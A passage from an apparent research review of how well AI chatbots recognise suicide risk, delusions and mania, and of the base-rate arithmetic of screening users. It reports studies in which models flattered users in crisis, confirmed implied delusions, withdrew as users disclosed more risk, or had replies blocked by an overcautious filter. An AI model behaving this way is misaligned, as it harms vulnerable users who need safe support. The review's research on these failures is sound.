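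The 35.3 percent of conversations counted as failures include many in which the model offered some help. The researchers examined 200 of the failures and found that in 94.5 percent the model had offered some route to human help during the conversation. Often the advice was generic, or the model had given a phone number earlier but left it out of the last reply, the only one that counted. In the other 5.5 percent, the model offered nothing. If that share holds for all the failures, it amounts to about 2 percent of the conversations in which a model had fully recognised the crisis. TIME's headline is fair if "help" means everything a clinician would want, but too harsh if it means any help.

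In a follow-up, 22 of the models compared their own deficient reply with one that met the missed item. For 85 percent of the lost marks, the model could identify the reply that met the item when shown the item, but did not rate that reply as the better one to send. For only 4.1 percent, it could not tell the two replies apart. Where the missing item was a crisis resource, the model's written explanation defended leaving it out 39.4 percent of the time. Some of those defences may be sound, since someone who has just written that she called the helpline yesterday and found it useless may not want the number again. Rein and colleagues leave open whether the models or the clinicians had the better judgement.

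Clinicians also agreed least often about recognition, giving unanimous verdicts on 75.1 percent of those items. They agreed slightly more often when the user only hinted at distress, so subtlety doesn't explain the disagreement. They differed over whether a chatbot must name what it has recognised or can just act on it. A chatbot that follows Anthropic's rule against claims about a user's mental state will act without naming it, so a strict marker could fail the chatbot for following the rule. In some of the apparent failures, the chatbot may therefore have noticed the distress without saying so.

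A model can also notice signs of danger and respond to them in the wrong way. For *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk*, the training organisation Sentio took seven risk factors from a review of fifty years of suicide research, including a previous attempt, hopelessness and a diagnosis of depression. It fed statements of these to a general-purpose model over whole conversations and compared the replies with clinical guidelines. As the disclosures accumulated, the model became less likely to invite the user to keep talking. Its replies changed with the disclosures, so it had registered them in some sense. Sentio tested only one model, and others may behave differently. A user who finds the model withdrawing as she discloses more may conclude that she has said too much. This withdrawal could plausibly result from training a model to refer serious cases to professionals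 without also training it to keep talking while the user decides whether to call.

### How Claude does in longer conversations

Anthropic published its own results in December 2025, separated by type of test. They show how often a model responded appropriately to signs of suicide or self-harm, which is only an indirect measure of whether it noticed them.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
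|---|---|---|---|
| A single message with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| A conversation of many turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Continuing a real conversation that an older model had handled | 36% | 73% | 70% |

The three models look almost equally safe when tested on single messages. In conversations with many turns, Opus 4.1 did well only a little more than half the time. A company that tested only single messages would have missed nearly all of the difference between its old model and its new ones. The test in the bottom row most resembles the 2025 cases, in which a chatbot had already spent days agreeing with someone. Even the newer models failed that test more than a quarter of the time.

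Rein and colleagues provide an outside comparison of the Fable models that followed. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.6 percent overall and Fable 5 scored 69.4 percent, but the newer model led because it answered more often. Fable 5 returned an empty reply, which counted as zero, on 7.5 percent of its attempts, compared with 1.7 percent for Fable 5.1. On the conversations that both answered, Fable 5.1 scored slightly lower, with 72.6 percent against 74.9 percent.

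The empty replies seem to come from a filter, since they arrived much faster than real answers and in exactly the same places each time. The filter was triggered more by agitation than by danger. It blocked 34.2 percent of attempts at conversations in which the user grew increasingly agitated and 13 percent of those involving psychosis, but only 0.8 percent of those about planning suicide. The researchers could not tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service through which they reached the model, and people using the Claude app may never encounter it.

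### Missed cases in real conversations

Simulations can't show how often a chatbot overlooks danger in ordinary use. Measuring that requires searching real conversations for cases the software missed. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) did this with 20,000 conversations from Ash, an app built for mental-health support. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes the app.

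Like Claude.ai, Ash has two safeguards, the conversational model's reply and a classifier that can show a banner. To check both, the researchers had a language model read every conversation four times and flag any sign of suicidal ideation or self-injury. Psychologists then read the conversations that the language model had flagged but the classifier had not.

The language model flagged 576 of the 10,000 conversations from September 2025 at least once. The classifier had already caught 300 of them, so psychologists read the other 276 and confirmed suicidal ideation or self-injury in 45. Ash's conversational model had offered crisis resources in 42 of the 45. The researchers required at least three flags out of four for another 10,000 conversations from December, because the looser rule had given the psychologists more to read than they could sustain. The psychologists read 68 of these conversations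 and confirmed suicidal ideation or self-injury in 35, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all 35.

The classifier missed 80 confirmed cases in total, and the conversational model caught 77 of them. Those 77 users would have received no crisis resources if the company had relied on the banner alone. One user had invented a code in which shapes stood for suicidal thoughts and colours for how close he was to acting on them. When he later used only the symbols, the classifier did not flag them, but the conversational model recognised the code from earlier and gave him crisis resources. The chatbot should therefore keep checking for signs of danger even when a classifier runs beside it.

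All three remaining cases concerned self-injury, not suicide. In the first, a user typed the ambiguous abbreviation "SH" at the end of a session. In the second, Ash got the user to promise to contact somebody but gave no number. In the third, Ash calmed a user who wanted to cut herself, again without giving a number, and she later wrote that the urge had gone away. Only the first looks like a failure to notice. The third might count as a success if judged by how she felt, but the researchers counted it as a miss because she received no crisis resources.

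This search would have missed any conversation that both the classifier and the language model had overlooked, so psychologists also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the software had classified them. Six contained suicidal ideation or self-injury. The language model had flagged all six, and Ash had given crisis resources in each.

Finding no missed case in 600 conversations limits how common such cases can be. If Ash missed danger in a share *p* of all conversations, the chance of drawing 600 without a miss would be (1 − *p*)^600, or roughly e^(−600*p*). That chance drops to 5 percent when 600*p* is about 3, so the researchers give 3 ÷ 600, or 0.5 percent, as the upper limit at 95 percent confidence.

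Only 1 percent of the sample contained any danger, so if Ash missed danger in 0.5 percent of all conversations, it would be missing about half of the dangerous ones. The sensitivity of the language model that did the flagging, meaning the share of real cases it catches, is also uncertain. It caught all six cases, but with so few, its true sensitivity could be as low as 54 percent. Ash may well catch far more than half of the dangerous conversations. To show this, psychologists would have to read several thousand randomly chosen conversations, since only about one in a hundred contains a case.

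The results would not apply to ChatGPT or Claude even if they were more precise, because Ash's developer trained it on psychotherapy material, its users come to talk about their mental health, and those in the study had agreed to share their data. In a general-purpose chatbot, a remark about being a burden may come twenty messages into a discussion of redundancy pay, where it stands out less. OpenAI and Anthropic could run the same kind of search on their own users' conversations. Both already scanned chats to produce the patterns they gave Transluce, so the obstacle is unlikely to be technical. However, having psychologists read such chats would intrude on users far more than counting patterns does.

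### Indirect cues

Current models mostly respond well to plain statements of danger and to plainly dangerous requests. When Stamatis and colleagues repeated an older test made up of clearly unsafe requests, Ash and six general-purpose models all responded properly nearly every time, so the test no longer separates good models from mediocre ones.

Chatbots respond less safely when users only hint at a delusion. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) simulated users with developing delusions and compared conversations that stated the delusion openly with ones that only implied it. When the delusion was implied, models were more likely to confirm it and to help with something harmful, and they offered fewer safety interventions. The models that confirmed delusions most also tended to enable the most harm, with a correlation of 0.77. The study measured replies, not whether models recognised the delusion,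 but the most natural explanation for the less safe replies to hints is that models often fail to recognise a delusion that the user doesn't spell out.

Newer models have the same weakness to some degree. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a benchmark by the company Mpathic that scores how well a model detects and interprets a problem and how well it replies. Licensed clinicians wrote scenarios with explicit and subtle signs of risk, and trained psychologists played them out with the chatbots over longer conversations. According to the headline, the chatbots struggled with the subtle signs.

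Assessment adds least when the danger is plain. If someone writes "I want to kill myself," a simple instruction to offer help would cover most of what he needs. Assessment is most useful when the user has said nothing outright, as with the man in OpenAI's example who asks where to buy a rope. But a model is also most likely to misjudge these messages, either by missing a danger or by seeing one that isn't there.

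### Drift over days and weeks

A user can also slide into danger so slowly that no single message reveals it. Common Sense Media and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab tested whether ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI and Claude miss this kind of decline. Experts used teenage test accounts to send the chatbots thousands of messages suggesting distress or an acute crisis. Dupré reports in *Fundamentally Unsafe* that they found performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations, which are more like the ones teenagers really have. This was partly because the chatbots missed warning signs, but the assessment also judged whether their support was safe. The findings apply to 2025 models, and Anthropic's figures suggest that performance in long conversations has since improved more than anything else.

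Rein and colleagues report that models score lower even on three-message conversations (68.5 percent) than on single messages (74.2 percent). The longer conversations may simply be harder, so the researchers don't conclude that models get worse as a conversation goes on. To find out, they had three clinicians mark each reply as safe or unsafe, but they dropped this measure because the clinicians' agreement was barely above chance, with a kappa of about 0.03. The same clinicians agreed reasonably well about final replies. If experts who have the whole transcript can't agree where a conversation went wrong, it is hard to say at which message a chatbot should have spoken up.

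Scale AI also collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to get a small Gemini model to respond badly. They succeeded in 18. The model flattered or agreed with a user in crisis in 15 conversations and reinforced psychosis in ten. Ordinary users are not trying to make the chatbot fail, and a larger model might resist better. But someone with a growing delusion may push the chatbot in much the same direction because he wants it to agree with him.

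All of these conversations fit into a sitting, whereas Allan Brooks's lasted three weeks. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) comes closer to that length by using a script of 30 messages, each representing one day. The imagined user is stressed, isolated and short of sleep. He begins with mildly odd experiences, asks increasingly suspicious questions about technology, and ends with psychotic ideas. A clinical psychologist checked the script, and the researchers sent it to fifteen models from four companies, most of them in late 2025. They sorted the models' behaviour over the simulated month into four patterns. Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation at the thirtieth message instead of answering it. It had evidently detected a problem, but a man who believes that technology is turning against him might take the sudden silence as proof.

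The script is the same whatever a model replies, which makes the comparison fair but leaves out how a real user would react. If a chatbot had asked on day five how he was sleeping, day six might have gone differently. The script also runs as one continuous conversation, so it doesn't test what happens when a user opens a new chat every morning and the model has no memory of the earlier ones.

### Conditions other than suicidality

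Most of the evidence concerns suicide and self-injury, and good results there are weak evidence about other conditions. Stamatis and colleagues warn that their method would need new instructions and new checks by clinicians before anyone used it for delusions, mania, substance use or eating disorders. Of the 718 conversations Rein and colleagues used, 36 deal with psychosis and 21 with eating disorders, and mania has no category of its own.

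Chatbots can handle some risks much worse than others. Stamatis and colleagues gave six general-purpose models ten prompts on self-harm and ten on eating disorders, running each prompt a hundred times. All six gave harmful answers more often on eating disorders. GPT-5.2 did so 29 percent of the time on self-harm and 54 percent on eating disorders, and Gemini 3 Flash did so 8 and 40 percent of the time. This is probably because a request for a strict diet looks more like an ordinary, harmless request than a question about cutting oneself does. The models ran without a system prompt, so the figures don't describe the apps, and the companies have since released newer models.

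*New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, describes a study of a wider range of conditions that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. The researchers tested nine chatbots in 810 simulated conversations, using 30 user profiles built from five vulnerabilities, including depression and psychosis. They found that chatbots can reinforce the harmful patterns associated with these conditions. For example, a chatbot that keeps reassuring an obsessive user may strengthen the need for reassurance while sounding kind. An emergency detector would not flag such a conversation because nothing in it looks like an emergency.

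There is a similar gap in testing for the man with the physics theory. Transluce simulated manic users, and its results suggest that a recent model is much less likely than GPT-4o to tell him he is a genius. But a model can decline to praise his theory because it found a flaw in the second step, without connecting his three hours of sleep with his hurry to reach forty professors before breakfast. To test whether it makes that connection, researchers would have to simulate him with a sound derivation and see whether the model still asks about his sleep.

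## How well chatbots name a condition

A chatbot might connect the man's short nights with his hurry to reach forty professors, but several conditions could explain both. To conclude that he is manic, it would have to go through the criteria that psychiatrists use, which in the United States come from the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM).

### What a manic episode requires

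The DSM has four requirements, which Marzani and Price Neff (2021), in *Bipolar Disorders*, set out for family doctors:

1. The person's mood is abnormally high, expansive or irritable and his energy is abnormally raised, most of the day and nearly every day, for at least a week. A shorter time is enough if he needs to be in hospital.
2. He shows at least three of seven symptoms (four if his mood is only irritable), and they are a noticeable change from how he usually is. The seven are grandiosity, less need for sleep, unusual talkativeness, racing thoughts, distractibility, a surge of activity, and risky behaviour such as spending sprees.
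3. The state badly disrupts his work or social life, requires hospital care or includes psychosis.
4. No drug or other illness accounts for it.

One such episode is enough for a diagnosis of bipolar I disorder, unless a condition such as schizophrenia explains it better. The table applies the requirements to the man with the email. Psychiatrists rely heavily on the last row, although it is not a formal criterion.

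| What a clinician needs to know | What he has already written | What a chatbot could get by asking | What it cannot get from him |
|---|---|---|---|
| High mood and energy for a week | Three hours' sleep a night for a week | When his mood rose, and how he feels at midday | How he looks and sounds |
| Three symptoms, and a change from usual | Little sleep, a grand theory, a burst of work | Whether he feels rested, is spending more, or is often like this | Whether he talks fast or can't sit still |
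| Serious disruption, hospital care or psychosis | A risky email | Missed work, quarrels, debts | Proof that his answers are true |
| No drug or illness behind it | Nothing | Medicines, drugs, known illnesses | A physical examination and blood tests |
| The view of someone who knows him | Nothing | What he says his wife thinks | What his wife thinks |

He looks like a close match, because the DSM's example of a reduced need for sleep is feeling rested after only three hours. But he hasn't said that he feels rested. The father of a newborn may also sleep three hours a night but want more. Asking whether he feels rested would help distinguish the two cases. His mood also may not have been high for the whole week of short nights. If it rose four days ago and his life is still in order, he could at most have hypomania, a milder state that lasts at least four days, according to Hopkins Guides'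 *Mania*.

Drugs and illnesses are harder to rule out. Marzani and Price Neff list steroids, antidepressants and stimulants among the drugs that can cause mania, and thyroid disease, multiple sclerosis, stroke and vitamin B12 deficiency among the illnesses. The man may not think to mention the steroid tablets he takes for his asthma, so a chatbot would have to ask. Even a truthful answer may not be enough, because an episode that starts during antidepressant treatment still counts as mania if it outlasts the drug's effects, and nobody can know on the first night whether it will.

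Psychiatrists also seek information from people who know the patient. *Epidemiological and clinical aspects of bipolar disorders* explains that a spouse, relative or close friend sometimes provides the key information, often because the patient does not experience hypomania as distress. *Bringing Attention to a Forgotten Age Group* describes a 75-year-old retired mechanical designer who worked on projects at odd hours and explained his short sleep by calling himself an "active person". He denied any physical aggression toward his wife, but other informants told the hospital that he had pushed her against a couch several times during an argument. A chatbot given only his account would have learned that he was energetic but would not have had the reports of aggression.

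People often don't recognise mania in themselves, even afterwards. *Low self-recognition and awareness of past hypomanic and manic episodes* used interviews to identify people in the general population who had had a hypomanic or manic episode. Only 22.5 percent of them recognised it, whereas 82.5 percent recognised that they had been depressed. Awareness during an episode also seems to fall as the illness gets worse. In *Factors Associated With Insight Toward Illness in Patients With Bipolar Disorder*, the patients with the most severe manic symptoms had the least insight. A chatbot that relies on users' own reports is therefore likely to do worst with the sickest users.

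### The San Francisco study

Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, tested whether general-purpose models could name the right disorder when someone had already gathered the facts. In *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning*, Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026) used written cases from a DSM teaching casebook, in which each case comes with its author's diagnoses. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions* that the team used 93 cases, some to refine their prompts and the rest to test GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

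When the researchers simply asked for diagnoses, GPT-4o did best. It found 76.7 percent of the correct diagnoses (its sensitivity), but only 40.4 percent of the diagnoses it gave were correct (its positive predictive value).

The researchers then adapted decision trees from a DSM handbook that helps clinicians tell similar disorders apart. Instead of asking the model for a diagnosis, they asked it yes-or-no questions about the case, such as whether a symptom had lasted long enough, and the answers led toward a diagnosis or away from it. The share of correct diagnoses rose to 65.3 percent, while sensitivity fell to 70.9 percent, a drop too small to rule out chance. The share probably rose because the trees made the model consider evidence against a diagnosis, whereas a direct request lets it list every disorder the case resembles.

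The questions needed several revisions because the models misread some of them. For example, the models had trouble telling "substance use" from the side effects of a medicine. In a case of suspected mania, that confusion could cause errors in checking whether a drug or another illness explains the symptoms.

### Newer models

The same group repeated the exercise with newer models in *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues, 2026). They used 106 cases, for which the casebook gives 163 diagnoses in all. Two of the four models, o3-pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were reasoning models. The researchers also tried a second step in which the model checked its own diagnoses in pairs to decide whether the patient needed both.

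| Model | Diagnoses given | Correct | Wrong | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 257 | 124 | 133 | 39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 233 | 125 | 108 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 213 | 127 | 86 | 36 |
| o3-pro | 183 | 135 | 48 | 28 |
| o3-pro with the second step | 166 | 126 | 40 | 37 |

The models found about the same number of correct diagnoses but differed widely in how many wrong ones they added. More than half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's diagnoses were wrong, compared with about a quarter of o3-pro's. How much a chatbot overdiagnoses therefore depends on the model, and OpenAI and Google have both released stronger models since.

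One casebook patient had no disorder, but every model diagnosed at least one. The mistake may be due as much to the prompt as to the models, because the prompt said that each patient had one or more diagnoses. Still, a user who asks a chatbot "what's wrong with me?" also assumes that something is wrong.

Other studies of written cases are mostly favourable to the models. The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health* covers seven such studies and describes performance as generally good. The models sometimes do better than professionals. In *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making*, one case described obsessive-compulsive disorder in someone with a history of sexual trauma. The professionals chose the intended diagnosis 46 percent of the time and the chatbots 91 percent. Many professionals chose post-traumatic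 stress disorder instead, presumably because they focused on the trauma.

Clinicians are not a perfect standard. *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-Based Large Language Models* (2026) describes agreement between mental health practitioners as often only poor to moderate. A good model may now be as reliable as many clinicians when the case is well written.

The models have more trouble estimating how likely they are to be right. *MentalBench* (2026) tested them on 24,750 synthetic cases of varying completeness and found that their confidence matched their accuracy poorly when disorders overlap. Mania overlaps with several conditions, and a chat usually leaves out some of the relevant information.

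### Why a chat is harder than a written case

A clinician who writes a textbook case has already done a large part of the diagnosis by choosing which facts to include. If the case were about the man with the email, the clinician would give his age and report that his wife had brought him in, that he had been depressed twice before, that his thyroid test was normal and that he didn't use drugs. The clinician would leave out everything else he had talked about that week.

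His real chat history might contain a recipe, a tax question, a joke about losing his mind, a question about his sister's lithium and a short story whose narrator hears voices. A chatbot would have to work out which of these are evidence about his own mental health. If it attributed the narrator's voices to him, it would conclude that he had psychosis, which would meet the third requirement for mania. If he sometimes uses the chatbot for role-play, even a sentence that begins with "I" may describe a character.

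Missing facts are also more ambiguous in a chat than in a textbook case. If a textbook case doesn't mention drugs, the reader can usually assume that they played no part. A user who doesn't mention drugs may not be taking any, but he may also think his drug use is irrelevant or be hiding it.

Doctors start with a list of possible causes, called the differential diagnosis, and narrow it down with questions and tests. Succi, a researcher who worked on a comparison of 21 chatbots on general medical problems, told TechTarget that this list "really sets the stage for the entire subsequent medical visit". The San Francisco group cites a 2026 study covering medicine broadly, in which models were accurate at the final diagnosis but poor at other stages of reasoning. Written cases mostly test the final diagnosis, but a chatbot in the middle of a conversation is still at the stage of listing possible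 causes.

Sarma told Dolan that he expected "much worse" performance in the real world than on written cases. His group also warns that its results may not apply to people who diagnose themselves online.

### A test with real interviews

*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) tested models on material closer to conversation. Psychiatrists interviewed an actor who played patients with depression, mania and schizophrenia in turn. The actor had a briefing but no script, and each interview lasted about half an hour. Ten models read the transcripts and marked each of 100 symptoms as present, absent or "not assessable". A group of 108 clinicians, mostly early in their careers, did the same from video. Three senior psychiatrists agreed on the correct answers.

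The best model, GPT-5.1, was right on 72 percent of the symptoms, compared with 68 percent for the average clinician. On the mania interview, it scored 76 percent and the clinicians 68 percent, but that gap could be due to chance after correcting for three comparisons. The researchers had also picked the best of ten models and several set-ups, which inflates the result. Weaker models did much worse. idw's *Study Provides Initial Evidence of AI's Potential in Psychopathological Assessment* (2026) stresses that these figures are for single symptoms, not diagnoses.

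In the study by Lenz and colleagues, GPT-5.1 disagreed with the experts 37 times about symptoms they had marked absent. It chose "not assessable" in 28 of those cases and wrongly found the symptom in only nine. Clinicians more often saw symptoms that weren't there. GPT-5.1's pattern of errors is nearly the opposite of the overdiagnosis in San Francisco. The two studies used different models, but their prompts also differed. Lenz and colleagues included an answer for insufficient evidence, while the San Francisco researchers asked for a list of diagnoses. Chatbots may overdiagnose partly because they aren't given the option of answering that they can't tell.

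GPT-5.1 also seems to have detected some limits of text. Assessing nine of the symptoms, including restlessness and rapidly changing mood, requires watching the patient. It marked these "not assessable" 63 percent of the time. In the schizophrenia interview, it got all nine wrong because the experts it was compared with could see what the transcript left out.

Even in this test, the models had a great deal of help. Trained psychiatrists had chosen the questions and kept the patient on the subject, so the transcripts contained the relevant answers. The models did not have to identify when to ask about symptoms such as poor sleep during a conversation about taxes or recipes.

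### Could a chatbot ask the missing questions?

Defenders of chatbots can reply that a chatbot could get much of the missing information by asking for it. It has no shortage of time, and it could go through the criteria one by one instead of guessing from an email. The decision trees support this, since the same models gave fewer wrong diagnoses when they had to answer questions in order. The study of people who had not recognised their own mania supports it too. Few of them knew that they had had an episode, but 85 percent reported being more active during it. Someone who would deny ever having been manic may readily report specific behaviour, such as painting a whole house in three nights.

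Clinicians already use fixed questions in this way. Marzani and Price Neff report that the Mood Disorder Questionnaire, a short form that patients fill in, correctly identifies 73 percent of people with bipolar disorder (its sensitivity) and 90 percent of people without it (its specificity). A chatbot could ask the same questions and, unlike a form, follow up on vague answers. Researchers have also begun to build systems that conduct a whole diagnostic interview. The early results are promising, but they come mostly from simulated patients and systems made for the purpose.

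Marzani and Price Neff consider the questionnaire useful for excluding bipolar disorder but insufficient to confirm it. NICE, which advises the health service in England, is stricter. In its guideline *Bipolar Disorder*, it tells family doctors not to use questionnaires to identify the disorder in adults. Better questions could give a chatbot good reason to send someone to a doctor, but the doctor would still have to examine him, test his thyroid and talk to his wife. The chatbot could suggest that he show her the conversation, but a man who thinks he has never been better may see no reason to.

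Questions would also be intrusive. The user asked for help with an email, and a proper interview about mania would cover his spending, sex life and drug use.

### When the user asks for a diagnosis

A woman who describes her moods and asks "could this be bipolar disorder?" has invited those questions. She has picked out the facts she thinks matter and made clear that they are about her, and she will probably answer if the chatbot asks for more. She has also named the condition herself, so Anthropic's rule against naming undisclosed conditions does not apply.

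A good answer could help her a lot. People with bipolar disorder usually seek treatment for depression or anxiety. Marzani and Price Neff warn against giving antidepressants alone to someone with bipolar I disorder, and they advise doctors to ask depressed patients about past highs. According to NICE's *Information for the public*, a family doctor may refer someone with depression who has ever felt very excited or out of control for at least four days in a row. A chatbot could ask her about such periods, explain why they matter, and suggest that she mention them at her appointment.

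But her question also resembles the direct request that produced so many wrong diagnoses in San Francisco. The answer to "could this be?" is almost always yes. She may also have read the criteria before writing and described only the weeks that fit them. The chatbot should therefore tell her what else could explain her moods, which facts would count against bipolar disorder, and which checks only a doctor can make.

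The man with the email has asked for none of this, and the chatbot has less information. Naming mania would also add little to the advice he needs. Whether the cause is mania, steroid tablets or an overactive thyroid, he should wait to send the email, sleep and see a doctor soon. NICE similarly advises family doctors who suspect mania to arrange a specialist appointment straight away, without waiting for a diagnosis. If the man is severely manic, he probably can't accept the label anyway.

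A chatbot can provide most of the benefit of naming a condition by describing the pattern instead. The best argument for naming it anyway is that so few people find out they have it. Only 17.5 percent of those with a past manic or hypomanic episode had consulted a health professional about it, and a name gives a person something to look up and take to a doctor. But the chatbot could tell the man that a week of little sleep and unusual energy has several possible causes, some of them serious, and that a doctor can check for them. If he asks which ones, it can name mania among them.

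A wife who asks whether her husband is bipolar falls between these cases. He has not asked for an answer, and psychiatrists have a rule against diagnosing public figures they haven't examined. But a psychiatrist would want to hear from her. A chatbot could help her write down what has changed, when it started and which medicines he takes. NICE tells patients they can bring a family member to the assessment, where her notes would be useful.

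## Why a good detector still flags many people who are well

The wife and the woman who asks about her own moods go to the chatbot because they already suspect a problem. A company that screens all its users mostly checks people who are well, so a flag is more likely to be mistaken even if the detector is just as good.

How often a flag is right depends on the detector's sensitivity (the share of real cases it catches), its specificity (the share of well people it leaves alone) and the base rate, which is how common the problem is among the people it checks. Together they give the positive predictive value:

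positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The part before the division sign is the share of all users whom the detector flags correctly. The part after it is that share plus the share whom the detector flags by mistake.

### One million users

Suppose a detector with 95 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity checks a million users in one week, and 0.15 percent of them, or 1,500 people, show signs of planning suicide. The detector finds 1,425 of these and misses 75. It also flags 1 percent of the other 998,500 users, which is 9,985 people. The share of flags that are right is

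1,425 ÷ (1,425 + 9,985) = 12.5 percent.

Seven in eight flags are therefore wrong. If the same detector screens for psychosis or mania at a base rate of 0.07 percent, it flags 665 people correctly and 9,993 incorrectly, so only about 6 percent of its flags are right.

A more sensitive detector would hardly help. Even if it caught all 1,500 people, only 13 percent of its flags would be correct, because the false alarms come from the much larger group of people who are well. For half its flags to be correct, the detector would have to flag only about one in 700 users who are well, instead of one in 100.

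ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in September 2026, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. At that scale, the detector in the example would raise 11.4 million flags about suicide every week. If each flag took five minutes to review, OpenAI would need almost 24,000 full-time reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up. OpenAI must therefore either send its reviewers a small fraction of such a detector's flags or leave many unread.

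False alarms also add up over time for each user. If a well person has a 1 percent chance of a false flag each week, and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a year is 1 − 0.99^52, or about 41 percent. In practice, the detector would probably misflag the same people repeatedly, such as crime novelists and people who joke about death. Fewer users would then get a false flag, but some would get one nearly every week.

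### Where the base rates come from

Both base rates come from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 percent show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. The shares of messages are lower, at 0.05 percent for explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01 percent for psychosis or mania. OpenAI warned that these estimates might change materially as its methods improved, but it does not appear to have published newer ones. In a footnote, it compared detecting such rare conversations to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

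Mowshowitz objected that the figures fall far below the rates in the general population. He estimated that the true rate of psychosis and mania is at least ten times higher than 0.07 percent, and that around 5 percent of people are suicidal at some point in a year. He concluded that either OpenAI's detection tools were not very good or most people with these conditions don't let them show in their messages. He thought it possible but unlikely that such people rarely use ChatGPT.

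Part of the gap exists because the figures measure different things. OpenAI counted explicit signs of planning or intent in a single week, and many people who have suicidal thoughts never make a plan. But if each of Mowshowitz's 5 percent had such thoughts in ten weeks of the year, about 1 percent of people would have them in any given week, which is still more than six times OpenAI's figure. Mowshowitz is probably right that OpenAI's count leaves out many people in danger.

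A detector with 99 percent specificity would flag about 1 percent of users even if nobody was in danger. OpenAI's estimates are far below 1 percent, which suggests that either its tools raise far fewer false alarms than the detector in the example, or the company corrected the raw counts. A detector can raise so few false alarms by flagging only the plainest cases, but it would then miss others. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and accepts some false alarms to catch a useful share of the dangerous conversations.

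If Mowshowitz is right, the numbers in the worked example have to change. Suppose 10,000 of the million users are suicidal this week but only 1,500 show it in what they write. The detector finds 1,425 of the 1,500 and, by accident, flags 85 of the 8,500 who show nothing. It still raises 11,410 flags, and 1,510 of them (13 percent) are now right. The flags are barely more reliable than before, and the detector has missed 85 percent of the people in danger. A company should not take the absence of a flag as evidence that a user is well.

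### What counts as a case

The base rate also depends on what researchers count. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. The model scored each conversation from 0 to 2 on how central mental health was, how much the user was seeking help, how clinical the language was and how severe the distress seemed.

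Under a strict definition, which required an identifiable real person explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem, 1,317 conversations qualified, or 0.21 percent. Under a broad definition, which included any conversation where mental health came up, even in passing, the count was 30,394, or 4.90 percent. McBain and colleagues argue that such differences in definition help explain why published estimates range from rare crises to very widespread use.

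The broad figure of 4.90 percent may be too high. Two people checked a random sample of 370 conversations, with a third settling their disagreements, and found that the model had a sensitivity of 87 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. At that specificity, the model would wrongly flag about 5 percent of unrelated conversations, which is enough to account for the whole figure. The sample was small, so the true specificity could be higher, but false alarms may still make up a good part of the figure.

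*Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites one analysis in which 1.9 percent of ChatGPT conversations concerned relationships and personal reflection, and another in which roughly 6 percent of Claude conversations involved personal guidance. Neither figure measures how many people are ill.

The same detector can look poor or excellent depending on the definition used. The table shows results for a detector with 95 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity, applied to a million users in the first two rows and a million conversations in the last two.

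| What counts as a case | Base rate | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 665 | 9,993 | 6% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,425 | 9,985 | 12.5% |
| A real person seeking help for a psychological problem | 0.21% | 1,995 | 9,979 | 17% |
| Any mention of mental health | 4.90% | 46,550 | 9,510 | 83% |

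A company could truthfully advertise that 83 percent of its flags are right if it counted every flagged mention of mental health as correct. Most of those flags would be for people who need no help, such as a student summarising an article on anxiety. To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know what counts as a correct flag, the base rate and the detector's accuracy.

### A detector that is right 99 percent of the time

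In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a filter built by Verily, a health technology company that employs most of them and paid for the study. Real messages from people in crisis are sensitive and hard to obtain, so they had language models write 1,800 messages. Half described a crisis, with 100 messages each for abuse, neglect, eating disorders, psychosis, self-harm, suicide, substance misuse, violence towards others, and mixtures of these. The other half were about things like appointments, insurance and test results. The messages imitated real texting, with misspellings, emojis and slang such as "unalive". Two clinicians labelled all the messages and agreed almost perfectly.

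Verily's filter missed nine of the 900 crises and wrongly flagged seven of the 900 ordinary messages. An OpenAI moderation tool wrongly flagged only one ordinary message but missed 523 crises. That comparison is somewhat unfair because the OpenAI tool is not meant to detect some of the categories, such as neglect. A third filter, from NVIDIA, made more than 200 errors of each kind.

The researchers also ran the filters on 794 mental-health messages written by people, from a collection published by NVIDIA. Again, half were crises. Verily's filter missed only seven crises but wrongly flagged 56 of the 397 harmless messages, so its specificity fell from 99.2 to 85.9 percent. The table gives the share of flags that were right in the tests and the share that Nelson and colleagues projected for when crises are rarer.

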